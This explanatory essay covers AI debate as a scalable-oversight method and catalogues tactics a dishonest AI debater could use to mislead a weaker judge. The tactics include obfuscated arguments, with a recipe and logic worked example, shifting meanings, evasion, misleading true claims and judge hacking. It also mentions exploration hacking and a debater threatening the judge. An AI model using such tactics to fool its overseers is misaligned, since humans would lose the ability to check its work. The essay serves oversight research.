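# Strategies a dishonest AI debater could use beyond plain advocacy

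## How AI debate works and where a dishonest debater has room to cheat

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who won. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a limited overseer can give accurate feedback to a more capable system.

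The need for debate is clearest when the work being checked is long and almost all of it is fine. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the theory of debate, borrows an example from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses. Moses held no elected office in New York, but he drafted state laws and included a few phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for the bills did not notice. If an AI system drafted laws, expert lawyers would have to read every line of every training example to catch the same trick. A second system that was as skilled as the drafter and had a reason to look for such phrases could point them out.

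### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the debate game in its simplest form. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole debate and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

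The reward depends on the judge's verdict, and no rule measures whether the debaters tell the truth. The design therefore relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that the best strategy against a strong opponent is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

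*AI Safety via Debate* uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. A judge who heard only these answers would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters do not list all the merits of either place, but their single line of argument stands in for the many they could have pursued, because each would have taken a better line if it had known of one.

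A debater in this game needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debating penalises a speaker who leaves any unanswered. This rule keeps debates short, but it also requires the judge to disregard an emotionally compelling point once a less important one proves misleading. Irving and colleagues concede that people may find this unnatural.

### A recursive debate about a code change

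*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that debate is usually recursive. The debaters split a claim into subclaims, argue about one of them, and split that one again if necessary. The judge rules only on the last subclaim.

Suppose an AI system has rewritten part of an online shop's software. The program used to look up each price in a database, but now it saves time by keeping prices in a cache, a store of ready results. The change touches forty files, and the judge is a programmer with ten minutes to spare. Debater A says the change is safe to adopt, and debater B says it is not.

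1. A supports its claim with three subclaims. The cache starts out with the right prices, every part of the program that alters a price also clears the cache, and nothing else relied on the code that the change removed.
2. B disputes the subclaim about clearing the cache.
3. A splits that subclaim. Prices change in three places (a web form, an administrator's tool and a nightly import), and each of them clears the cache.
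4. B disputes the nightly import.
5. A replies that the import saves the new prices and then clears the cache on line 93.
6. B points to line 88, where the import stops early if it has just saved more than 1,000 prices.
7. The judge reads lines 80 to 95, sees that a large import never reaches line 93, and rules for B.

The judge has read sixteen lines out of forty files. Line 88 is the crux, the point that determines the right answer and that the judge can decide once someone shows it. It settles the whole dispute because each claim above it held only if all of that claim's parts held, so if a large import leaves old prices in the cache, the change is not safe.

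Irving and colleagues give the procedure a mathematical form. If a debater lies about how many primes there are below some number, it must also lie about the count in at least one half of the range. The opponent names that half, the debater commits to a count for each of the two quarters within it, and they repeat this until one number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty halvings. Irving and colleagues' theorem about the complexity class PSPACE shows that, with perfect play, debate can settle problems far beyond what the judge could solve alone.

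In the code debate, perfect play assumed that B knew which branch held the fault and that the judge would read line 88 correctly when B pointed to it. Most opportunities to cheat involve one of these assumptions failing.

### Training, use and the choice of sides

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models. A model debates itself and the verdict serves as the reward, so training strengthens whatever wins. After training, the model can answer a user's question with just its opening answer, without a debate. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debates during use, with every answer or action open to challenge and further training at regular intervals. Other researchers prompt models to argue without training them to do so. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and they offer their results as a proxy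 for how useful debate would be in training.

A prompted model argues in the ways that its prompt and earlier training suggest. A model in debate training tries many ways of arguing and keeps those that earn reward, so it can find ways to cheat that nobody had thought of. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses debate in reinforcement learning where an AI model supplies the reward (RLAIF). A generator solves a mathematics problem, a critic responds to the solution, and a weaker model acts as judge, voting eight times on whether the answer is right. The judge does not change during training. Each side's reward is its share of the votes, so if six favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A quirk of the judge that shifts one vote in eight therefore gives the side that exploits it an extra eighth of the total reward on every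 problem where the trick works.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) observes that a judge does more harm by endorsing a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, because the endorsement teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the rejection only withholds a reward.

Studies also differ in who chooses the sides. In the original game, debaters pick their own answers and may agree, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, so that one debater must defend a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues did this in their small trial with images of handwritten digits, reasoning that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy. Assigning sides gives researchers a steady supply of dishonest arguments, and red-team debates, in which people play the liar as cunningly as they can, depend on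 it. But it tells researchers little about how often debaters would lie if they could choose their answers.

Some arrangements fall in between. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree. However, even when a debater is nominally free to choose, the reward can in effect assign it a side. The critic in the 2026 training study has no assigned side, and one version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, yet it gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution.

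### Plain advocacy and consultancy

A debater on the wrong side can argue without cheating. Plain advocacy means making the best direct case for one's side, without manipulating the protocol, the judge's attention or the structure of the argument. An advocate for the faulty code change could cite the speed gain, describe the tests that passed and answer each objection as well as the facts allow. Not volunteering line 88 would still count as plain advocacy, but acting to keep B or the judge from finding it would not, for instance by evading a direct question about the import. The distinction is unclear in some cases, but plain advocacy gives the experiments a baseline. A trick is worth worrying about to the extent that it wins more often than plain advocacy would.

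In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for an answer with no opponent, usually while the judge asks it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. If a trick fools judges as often in debate as in consultancy, the opponent has given them no protection against it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the consultant argues for the right answer and the wrong one equally often, so the judge learns nothing from which side it takes. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer, because debate too easily looks good against a consultant that must defend an answer it would reject. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

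### Six strategies beyond advocacy

| Strategy | What the dishonest debater does | Part of the protocol it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | Builds a large argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate at reasonable cost | The opponent's duty to point to the faulty step |
| Burying the crux | Keeps the deciding point out of the exchange or loses it among minor ones | The debaters' control over what the judge reads, within a length limit |
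| Shifting meanings | Uses a term in one sense here and another there, as convenient | Recursion, which follows one branch and drops the context of the rest |
| Steering judge queries | Draws the judge's checks towards the sound parts of a bad argument | The judge's small budget of queries |
| Selective concession | Admits some points to gain credibility or to move scrutiny elsewhere | The habit of treating agreed points as settled, and the judge's trust in candour |
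| Direct judge hacking | Wins through length, tone or anything else that the judge overrates | The use of the verdict as the reward |

Debater A could have tried any of these on the code change. It could have broken its claim into hundreds of steps about the order in which parts of the program run, so that B knew some step must be false but not which one. It could have answered the question about the nightly import with a long account of the web form, using up the remaining statements. It could have said that the import "clears" the cache, meaning in one branch that it empties the cache and in another that it marks old prices for removal later. If the judge had time to open only two files, A could have recommended the two with the fewest problems. It could have volunteered that a comment was out of date to seem more trustworthy. Or it could have written so lengthily and confidently that a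 judge swayed by both gave line 88 too little weight.

The categories overlap. Burying affects what reaches the judge and steering affects what the judge then verifies, but one evasive reply can do both. The dishonest debater can also be the one attacking a sound code change, and it can invent a fault as easily as A can hide one.

How well any of this works depends on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that adds to a strong judge's reasoning and magnifies a weak judge's biases. The essay suggests, only as an intuition, that debate might work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists the exploitation of judges as an open challenge for debate training.

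### Four tests of danger

The six strategies are not equally worrying, and four questions help to rank them.

1. Does the strategy reverse verdicts in experiments?
2. What does it cost the attacker compared with the defender?
3. Does training find it unprompted?
4. Does a known rule remove it, and at what price?

A strategy reverses a verdict when it leads the judge to pick the wrong answer and the judge would have picked the right one against plain advocacy. Rates over many debates are stronger evidence of this than one striking transcript. A strategy can also do harm without reversing the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can shape what else the judge comes to believe by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

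The effort needed to refute a lie matters because debaters have limited computing power. Buhl and colleagues require that no dishonest answer earn more than an honest one when both sides play their best with realistic amounts of computing power. In the code debate, A's lie about the import took one sentence and B refuted it with one line number, so refuting the lie took about as little effort as telling it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a much larger imbalance, in which a dishonest debater with modest computing power can force its opponent to solve an intractable problem in order to win. Making both debaters somewhat stronger would not remove that imbalance.

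Training rewards whatever wins, so a trick that models use without being asked is a more immediate danger than one that only an ingenious person has managed so far. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A trick's absence from a training run is weaker evidence than its appearance, because the model may have been too weak to find it or the run too short. Buhl and colleagues also warn of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a rewarding move so that training cannot reinforce it.

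A remedy can do as much harm as good. In the 2026 training study, limits of up to 150 words on critiques kept the critic from overwhelming the judge, but such limits may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle and correct objection. Buhl and colleagues accept a different drawback. The protocol in their safety case returns no answer to questions that do not meet its conditions, which avoids false answers but makes the protocol of little use if such questions are common.

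## Evasion, shifting meanings and misleading truths in human test debates

People made the first serious attempts to cheat at AI debate. In the second half of 2019, a small team at OpenAI had people who knew physics play both debaters before judges who did not. Whenever the dishonest side found a way to win, the team looked for a rule to stop it. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020) describes the early tactics and the first set of rules. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) adds several more.

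Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for understanding more than calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the cube melts. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water.) One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

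The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they tended to rush. But the debates also failed with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, so carelessness was not the only problem. For later debates, the team required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly, to show they could follow an argument, and to get at least one easy physics question wrong, to exclude people who might be able to judge the answers without the debate.

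### Evasion

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, call it badly specified or answer with another question, and the judge lost track of which objections still stood. Both sides often ended up restating their most compelling point.

In one exchange about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a new question, which gave them more time and changed the subject.

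A more attentive judge would not fully solve this. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists who each say that the other has made a mistake. The listener cannot tell which alleged mistake to pursue. The debaters can, so the team wrote rules that let them direct the debate:

1. Both debaters, at the same time, support their positions with two to four short claims.
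2. Each then lists objections to the other's argument.
3. The debater under attack either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. The judge decides the final round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

A debater can no longer escape an objection by changing the subject, because the subject of the next round is fixed. The rules did not specify who should choose among the challenged objections. To be conservative, the team gave that choice to the dishonest debater. A later version let either debater make the choice by giving up some of its score.

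### True claims that mislead

A debater can also mislead without saying anything false. Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest side often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made true statements within that framework. When the dishonest side presented this framework compellingly, the honest side spent the debate attacking it and never built a case of its own. This was one reason for having both sides state their arguments at the same time.

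For the ice cube, a dishonest debater might say that the bubble makes the cube larger than solid ice of the same weight, that the air escapes as the cube melts, and that escaped air takes up no room in the glass. All of this is true, but it wrongly suggests that the water level will fall. The debater leaves out that the bubble never added to the volume of water displaced and only made more of the cube stick out above the surface.

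Recursion makes this trick harder to answer, because an honest debater who must dispute one of the three claims will lose whichever one they choose. The February rules already allowed objections to an argument's structure. By December, Barnes and Christiano had added to every round the standing question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round and explain there why the escaping air does not matter.

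They also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, because truth can be hard to determine. For example, is "the King of France is bald" false, or does it fail to apply? The judge instead compares two answers to a question and picks the better one, so an accurate but unhelpful answer can lose.

Dishonest debaters can use both evasion and misleading truths to keep the judge from the crux. An evasive debater stops the exchange from reaching a point that the opponent has raised. A debater with a misleading framework makes the point look irrelevant, so it may never come up. Recursive debate is vulnerable to both because it examines only claims that somebody has made. If nobody mentions displacement, no series of objections to the existing claims will lead the judge to it. The standing question provides a way back to the crux, but the judge still has to understand why a list of accurate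 statements gives the wrong impression.

Later studies of persuasion suggest that this is difficult. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), raters agreed less about which statements were technically true but pushed people towards a wrong answer than about any other feature of the conversations. Such statements were nevertheless associated with more successful persuasion. However, persuaders used misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, so an honest opponent would usually have had a plain falsehood to attack. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a model told to make only true claims could still increase belief in conspiracy theories, though it was much better at debunking them. No opponent answered the persuader in either study.

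In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in short detective stories, with instructions to stick to the facts of the story. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by anchoring the reader on an early impression, using logical fallacies, or adding jargon or extra length. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect alone.

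The figure probably overstates what such rhetoric would achieve against a live opponent. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or the padding. They also did not test a rule like the standing question, which is meant to give the opponent a chance to answer.

### Terms that change their meaning

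The stricter format gave dishonest debaters a new opening because debaters could rarely fit precise language into it. They had 250 characters to state an argument, often about concepts the judge had never encountered, and each round dropped most of the context from the previous one.

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to establish Y. They claim that X is true and that X implies Y. X has two readings, one that is true but does not imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes X, the debater defends the first reading. If the opponent disputes the step from X to Y, the debater switches to the second. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

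Barnes and colleagues illustrate shifting meanings with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a debater could claim there are five by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are right but 5 is counted twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong. The location of the error therefore depends on a word the debater has not defined.

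The tactic of shifting a term's meaning first came up in an argument about an iceberg with air trapped inside. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but it stays the same if the term means the ice and air together, and this combined displacement determines whether water spills. Honest debaters tried to explain the switch in the space they had, but this did not work reliably. The judge could not simply punish vagueness either, because honest debaters were also vague at that length.

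The team responded with cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot tell which reading would be convenient. The opponent can put the same question to fresh copies about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

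In the iceberg debate, the question would be whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or both the ice and the air. The honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling if the copies say the ice alone, and the claim that displacement increases if they say both. If the copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge their contradictory answers.

A copy might also refuse to choose. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the refusal as proof of evasion. They admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

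Barnes told Filan that she first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they would need. This was unworkable because no list could cover everything a hostile opponent might ask. Questioning a saved copy of the debater commits the debater to its answers without such a list. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still describes a version of this rule, in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask it to declare a statement true or false.

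Cross-examination may have odd effects in training. The two debaters are normally copies of one model, and the honest one relies on this to predict what the other will say. A dishonest debater therefore benefits from giving answers that its own copies will match but its opponent cannot predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical, teammates must make the same move, and nobody can communicate secretly. They think the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so training might never settle.

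### Overstated probabilities and linked claims

Debaters are often unsure of a claim and need to give a probability. If the judge only declares a winner, a debater can win more often by overstating its confidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The higher figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. A model trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

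Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, a way of awarding points that gives people their best average score when they report the probability they really believe. One example is the logarithmic score, which gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. All scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false | Total over 100 such claims (98 true, 2 false) |
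|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.0202 | −3.912 | −9.80 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −18.43 |

The exaggerator gains about 0.02 points on each of the 98 true claims (1.97 in total) and loses about 5.3 on each of the two false ones (10.6 in total). It wins 98 of the 100 comparisons but finishes 8.6 points behind.

In general, if a claim is true with probability p and a debater states a probability of q, the debater's average score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. This changes the debater's behaviour only if training rewards the score itself rather than the number of wins.

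The rule depends on somebody finding out whether the claim is true. In a debate, the judge's ruling is used instead, so the best figure to state is the probability that the judge will accept the claim. Barnes and Christiano found a related limit when they laid out honest arguments about physics as trees of small claims. At the ends of the branches, the two sides disagreed by at most a few points, about 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, and they thought this was probably too much to ask.

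Giving each claim a separate probability can also misrepresent what a debater knows. In the previous section's example of the online shop's code change, suppose debater B has seen an out-of-date price. Only the web form or the nightly import could have caused it, and B does not know which. Debater A claims that the web form works and that the import works. If B gives each claim a 50% chance, a judge who multiplies these probabilities will conclude there is a 25% chance that both work, although B knows they can't both work.

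The fix is conditioning, in which a debater answers each later question as if its earlier answers were right. B now gives the web form a 50% chance of working and, if it does work, gives the import no chance of working too. The product of the two probabilities is zero, as it should be. B can thus state exactly what it knows about the two claims together without finding the fault. However, conditioning does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

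### Rules that people cannot follow

Human debaters can state claims, raise objections, argue about which answer a round supports and give conditional probabilities, but they cannot copy themselves or erase their recent memories. Full cross-examination therefore works only for models. A model can also share its internal computations with its opponent, which is supposed to let the honest side know what the dishonest side would answer.

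The researchers devised two substitutes. The first is backtracking, in which a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an earlier statement can return to the point where the statement first appeared and continue the debate from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could backtrack indefinitely. In the second, debaters work in teams, and a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers for the person who made it. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

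In an earlier version of the team method, the challenging side won if one of its members could tell which of two answers came from the absent teammate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and a reader of their post soon pointed out a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose would do better to call for a challenge.

### How much the human debates can prove

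Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team mostly debated among themselves and with a few contractors, and Barnes played both sides in at least one debate. They dropped statistical comparisons early on because a target of 90% accuracy let them judge each new rule faster. As a result, neither write-up reports how many debates were won through evasion or ambiguity, or how accurate judges were before and after a rule was added.

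The choice of questions limits the evidence further. The team wanted problems with one clear answer that the debaters could explain step by step. They had trouble with a question about slinky springs because videos showed what happens but nobody could say why. Many real disputes depend on evidence that shows what happens without explaining it, and the team did little to test the rules on such questions.

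In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for volunteers who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The plan was to start with a small pilot and, if the rules held up, recruit more people or offer prizes. The December update explains how a dishonest debater can still win but gives no win rates.

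These debates are good evidence that the tactics exist but only weak evidence that the rules defeat them, because a model that has practised against a rule for thousands of rounds may beat it even if a handful of people could not. Barnes did tell Filan that she thought rule changes had fixed ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point, but not obfuscated arguments. However, she saw the rules mainly as a way to separate fixable problems from deep ones, and did not expect developers to adopt them as written.

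All the rules depend on the judge following instructions. Barnes worried that a debater might persuade the judge not to, for example by warning that the judge would suffer horribly for picking the other side.

### Later criticism of the rules

One of those instructions, from Barnes and colleagues, told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so that catching a debater in one clear lie is enough to decide the debate. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* calls this strange behaviour for a judge and would have people weigh each statement on its merits. Barnes and colleagues argue that the assumption need not be true, provided that honesty beats every dishonest strategy when judges follow it. But early in training both sides may well lie, and the team conceded that such a judge might not reward a debater for lying less.

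*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (May 2026), by a former school debater, proposes borrowing rules from American policy debate, a competitive format for teams of two. It responds to a training project in which AI critics saved their best objection for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. Policy debate forbids new arguments in the closing speeches and gives the last word to the side that must prove its case. It also has cross-examination after each opening speech, but the person being questioned remembers the whole debate and can choose whichever meaning is convenient. The author had not seen the 2020 posts when writing and added links to them a day later.

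Two researchers who had competed in debate replied that human formats are more useful as a warning. David Africa pointed out that debaters learn to speak very fast and misuse buzzwords because judges reward it, and that extra roles make it harder to reason about a model training against itself. Ethan Elasky objected that policy debaters must present their whole case at the start, whereas AI debate is supposed to handle arguments too large for anyone to write out. For free-text debates, he suggested a narrower rule against late objections, requiring every argument to appear in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new.

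## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

An argument too large for anyone to write out in full can contain a mistake that even its author cannot find. Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments in 2020, after writing rules against evasion and shifting meanings. Those rules help an honest debater show the judge a flaw, but they depend on the debater knowing where it is. In some of the physics debates, the honest debater knew that the other side's conclusion was false but could not say which step was wrong.

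Plans for a perpetual-motion machine roughly illustrate the difficulty. A physicist knows at once that the machine cannot work, because it would create energy from nothing. Finding the error in forty pages of calculations about its weights and levers could take a week, and the inventor may not know where the error is either.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but only a few of the argument's many steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. There are also so many steps that checking some at random would probably miss the wrong ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

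Cross-examination does not help here. It catches a debater that changes its answers to suit the dispute, but this debater can explain every step consistently. A saved copy of the debater can't locate the error any better than its opponent can.

Researchers had known for years that perfect play in debate could require more computing power than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create this situation in ordinary language, without relying on a famously hard computation.

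### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano's recipe starts from an answer that the debater has to defend, whether or not it is true.

1. Choose a subclaim related to the answer. It should probably be true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make it substantive enough that anyone who accepted it, even wrongly, could use it to support the answer.
3. Make it sound like something an honest debater would say.
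4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend each of these two claims in the same way.

The honest debater would dispute the subclaim if it were obviously false, or the step from the subclaim to the answer if the subclaim were obviously true. When the subclaim has a 50% chance of being true, the honest debater knows that something is wrong but has to guess where.

After many repetitions, wrong guesses leave the dishonest debater in a strong position. It either is now defending a claim that happens to be true or has collected enough unchallenged false assumptions to easily support a false conclusion.

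### A worked example in logic

Suppose a debater must defend a false statement, F. It picks another statement, A, which has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F.

In formal logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "A implies F" is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of the claims "A" and "A implies F" is false, and the honest debater has no better than an even chance of picking it.

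The dishonest debater now supports each claim with two more, using new statements B and C that are also 50% likely to be true.

- To defend A, it claims (1.1) that B implies A, and (1.2) that if B implies A, then A is true.
- To defend "A implies F", it claims (2.1) that C implies "A implies F", and (2.2) that if C implies "A implies F", then A implies F.

The reasoning is valid in both cases, so anyone who accepts all four claims must accept F, but one of the four is always false.

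| Facts | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | (1.1) B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | (1.2) If B implies A, then A |
| A is true, C is true | (2.1) C implies "A implies F" |
| A is true, C is false | (2.2) If C implies "A implies F", then A implies F |

In the second row, A and B are both false. "B implies A" counts as true because B is false, so Claim 1.2 goes from a true statement to a false one and fails. If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one in four.

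If A is true, "B implies A" is true whether or not B is. The debater therefore supports A with "B implies A" instead of B, so that this half of the argument contains no error. B might be false, which would give the opponent a second error to find.

Each further round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After k rounds there are 2<sup>k</sup> claims, or 1,024 after ten rounds. Checking ten at random finds the false one about 1% of the time. After twenty rounds there are more than a million claims, and ten random checks find the false one about once in 100,000 attempts.

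Recursive debate normally avoids this search by letting the opponent choose which branch to follow. Here the opponent has to guess correctly ten times in a row to reach the flaw, so in 1,023 debates out of 1,024, the dishonest debater ends up defending a true claim before the judge.

Stating probabilities gives the honest debater little help. For arguments that combine many uncertain points, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. In the ten-round argument, the honest debater can say only that each final claim is 99.9% likely to be true. If the dishonest debater says 100%, the judge must choose between two figures a tenth of a percentage point apart.

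### A number too large to factor

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover the two primes from a number like this, but quick tests can show whether a number is prime without revealing its factors.

The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, because a test shows that the number is not prime. The debater supports the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies non-prime numbers correctly.

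The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, both claims are equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false. But if it could reliably tell which, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody knows how to factor numbers like this efficiently. Halving worked in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate because the opponent knew at each stage which half contained the lie.

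The dishonest debater can also make the honest side's complaint in return, saying that one of the two steps in the proof must be wrong, although it does not know which. If the debaters keep splitting both arguments, each debate ends with one side saying that a step is correct and the other saying that it is only probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is far easier than factoring a huge number. If the dishonest debater failed to find a mistake in the proof, that would be good evidence that there is none, whereas the honest debater's failure to produce a factor would mean very little. Barnes and Christiano think people could learn to recognise arguments of this kind and ban them.

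An opponent's failure to find a flaw is strong evidence that an argument is sound only if the opponent would probably have found one. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument contains a flaw, and the opponent then fails to find one. The judge should lower that estimate to about 1% if the opponent would catch 99% of such flaws, but only to just under 50% if the opponent would catch 1% of them.

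An obfuscated argument succeeds only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw in the honest argument if there were one. Barnes and Christiano describe three ways this can happen. The opponent might have been unable to find such a flaw, the honest debater might not know whether the opponent could have found it, or the honest debater might know that the opponent could have, but only from long experience that it cannot pass on to the judge.

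### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions in which the dishonest answers to the lower questions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the question above them. In one tree, two "yes" answers are meant to show that something speeds up.

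The researchers could find no easy way to locate the errors except by checking every question. At all the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake. One reader of their post noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread its doubt evenly over the claims, as a person would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

For comparison, they also laid out parts of honest physics arguments as trees. Two of these trees already had around 30 questions each when less than half filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two sides were never more than about four percentage points apart.

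These small disagreements can add up to a large one. If an argument depends on thirty independent claims and each has a 4% chance of being false, the chance that they are all true is only 29%. A dishonest debater can reject the whole argument while accepting that each claim is very likely true.

A small error in the judge's own probability can therefore favour the dishonest debater. Suppose the honest debater puts a true claim at 99.9% and the dishonest debater puts it at 96%. Under the logarithmic score, the honest figure does better only if the judge's probability is above about 98.9%, so a judge who was 97% sure of the claim would favour the dishonest debater.

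A third honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 questions, and only one of its branches was complete. Its author expected the honest side to lose if the judge ruled on one claim, because she had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of air. A correct argument can therefore lose because of how its author divided it up.

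The tactic also appeared in debates without a fixed structure. It was less obviously useful there, because free text gave a dishonest debater many other ways to cheat.

### Can a judge tell them from honest arguments?

Length is the most obvious warning sign. An obfuscated argument has to be long and conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion depends on all its parts being true. But Barnes and Christiano's honest trees were also long and fairly conjunctive. If a judge distrusted every argument of this shape, a dishonest debater could defeat a correct one by saying it probably contained a mistake somewhere.

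Spot checks do little to distinguish a sound argument from one with a single false claim. Suppose an argument has 1,024 final claims and is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false claim. If the judge checks ten claims and finds them all true, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.2%. To reach 90%, the judge would have to check about 910 of them. Barnes and Christiano point out that with that much time, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check every step.

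Random checks work much better when an argument can survive some mistakes. If a conclusion would be wrong only when at least a fifth of its supporting claims were false, ten random checks would catch a false claim in a bad argument about 89% of the time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent win if it can show that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. A debater who relied on 50 papers out of 99 to show that most of the literature supported its claim would lose, because one bad paper would overturn the majority.

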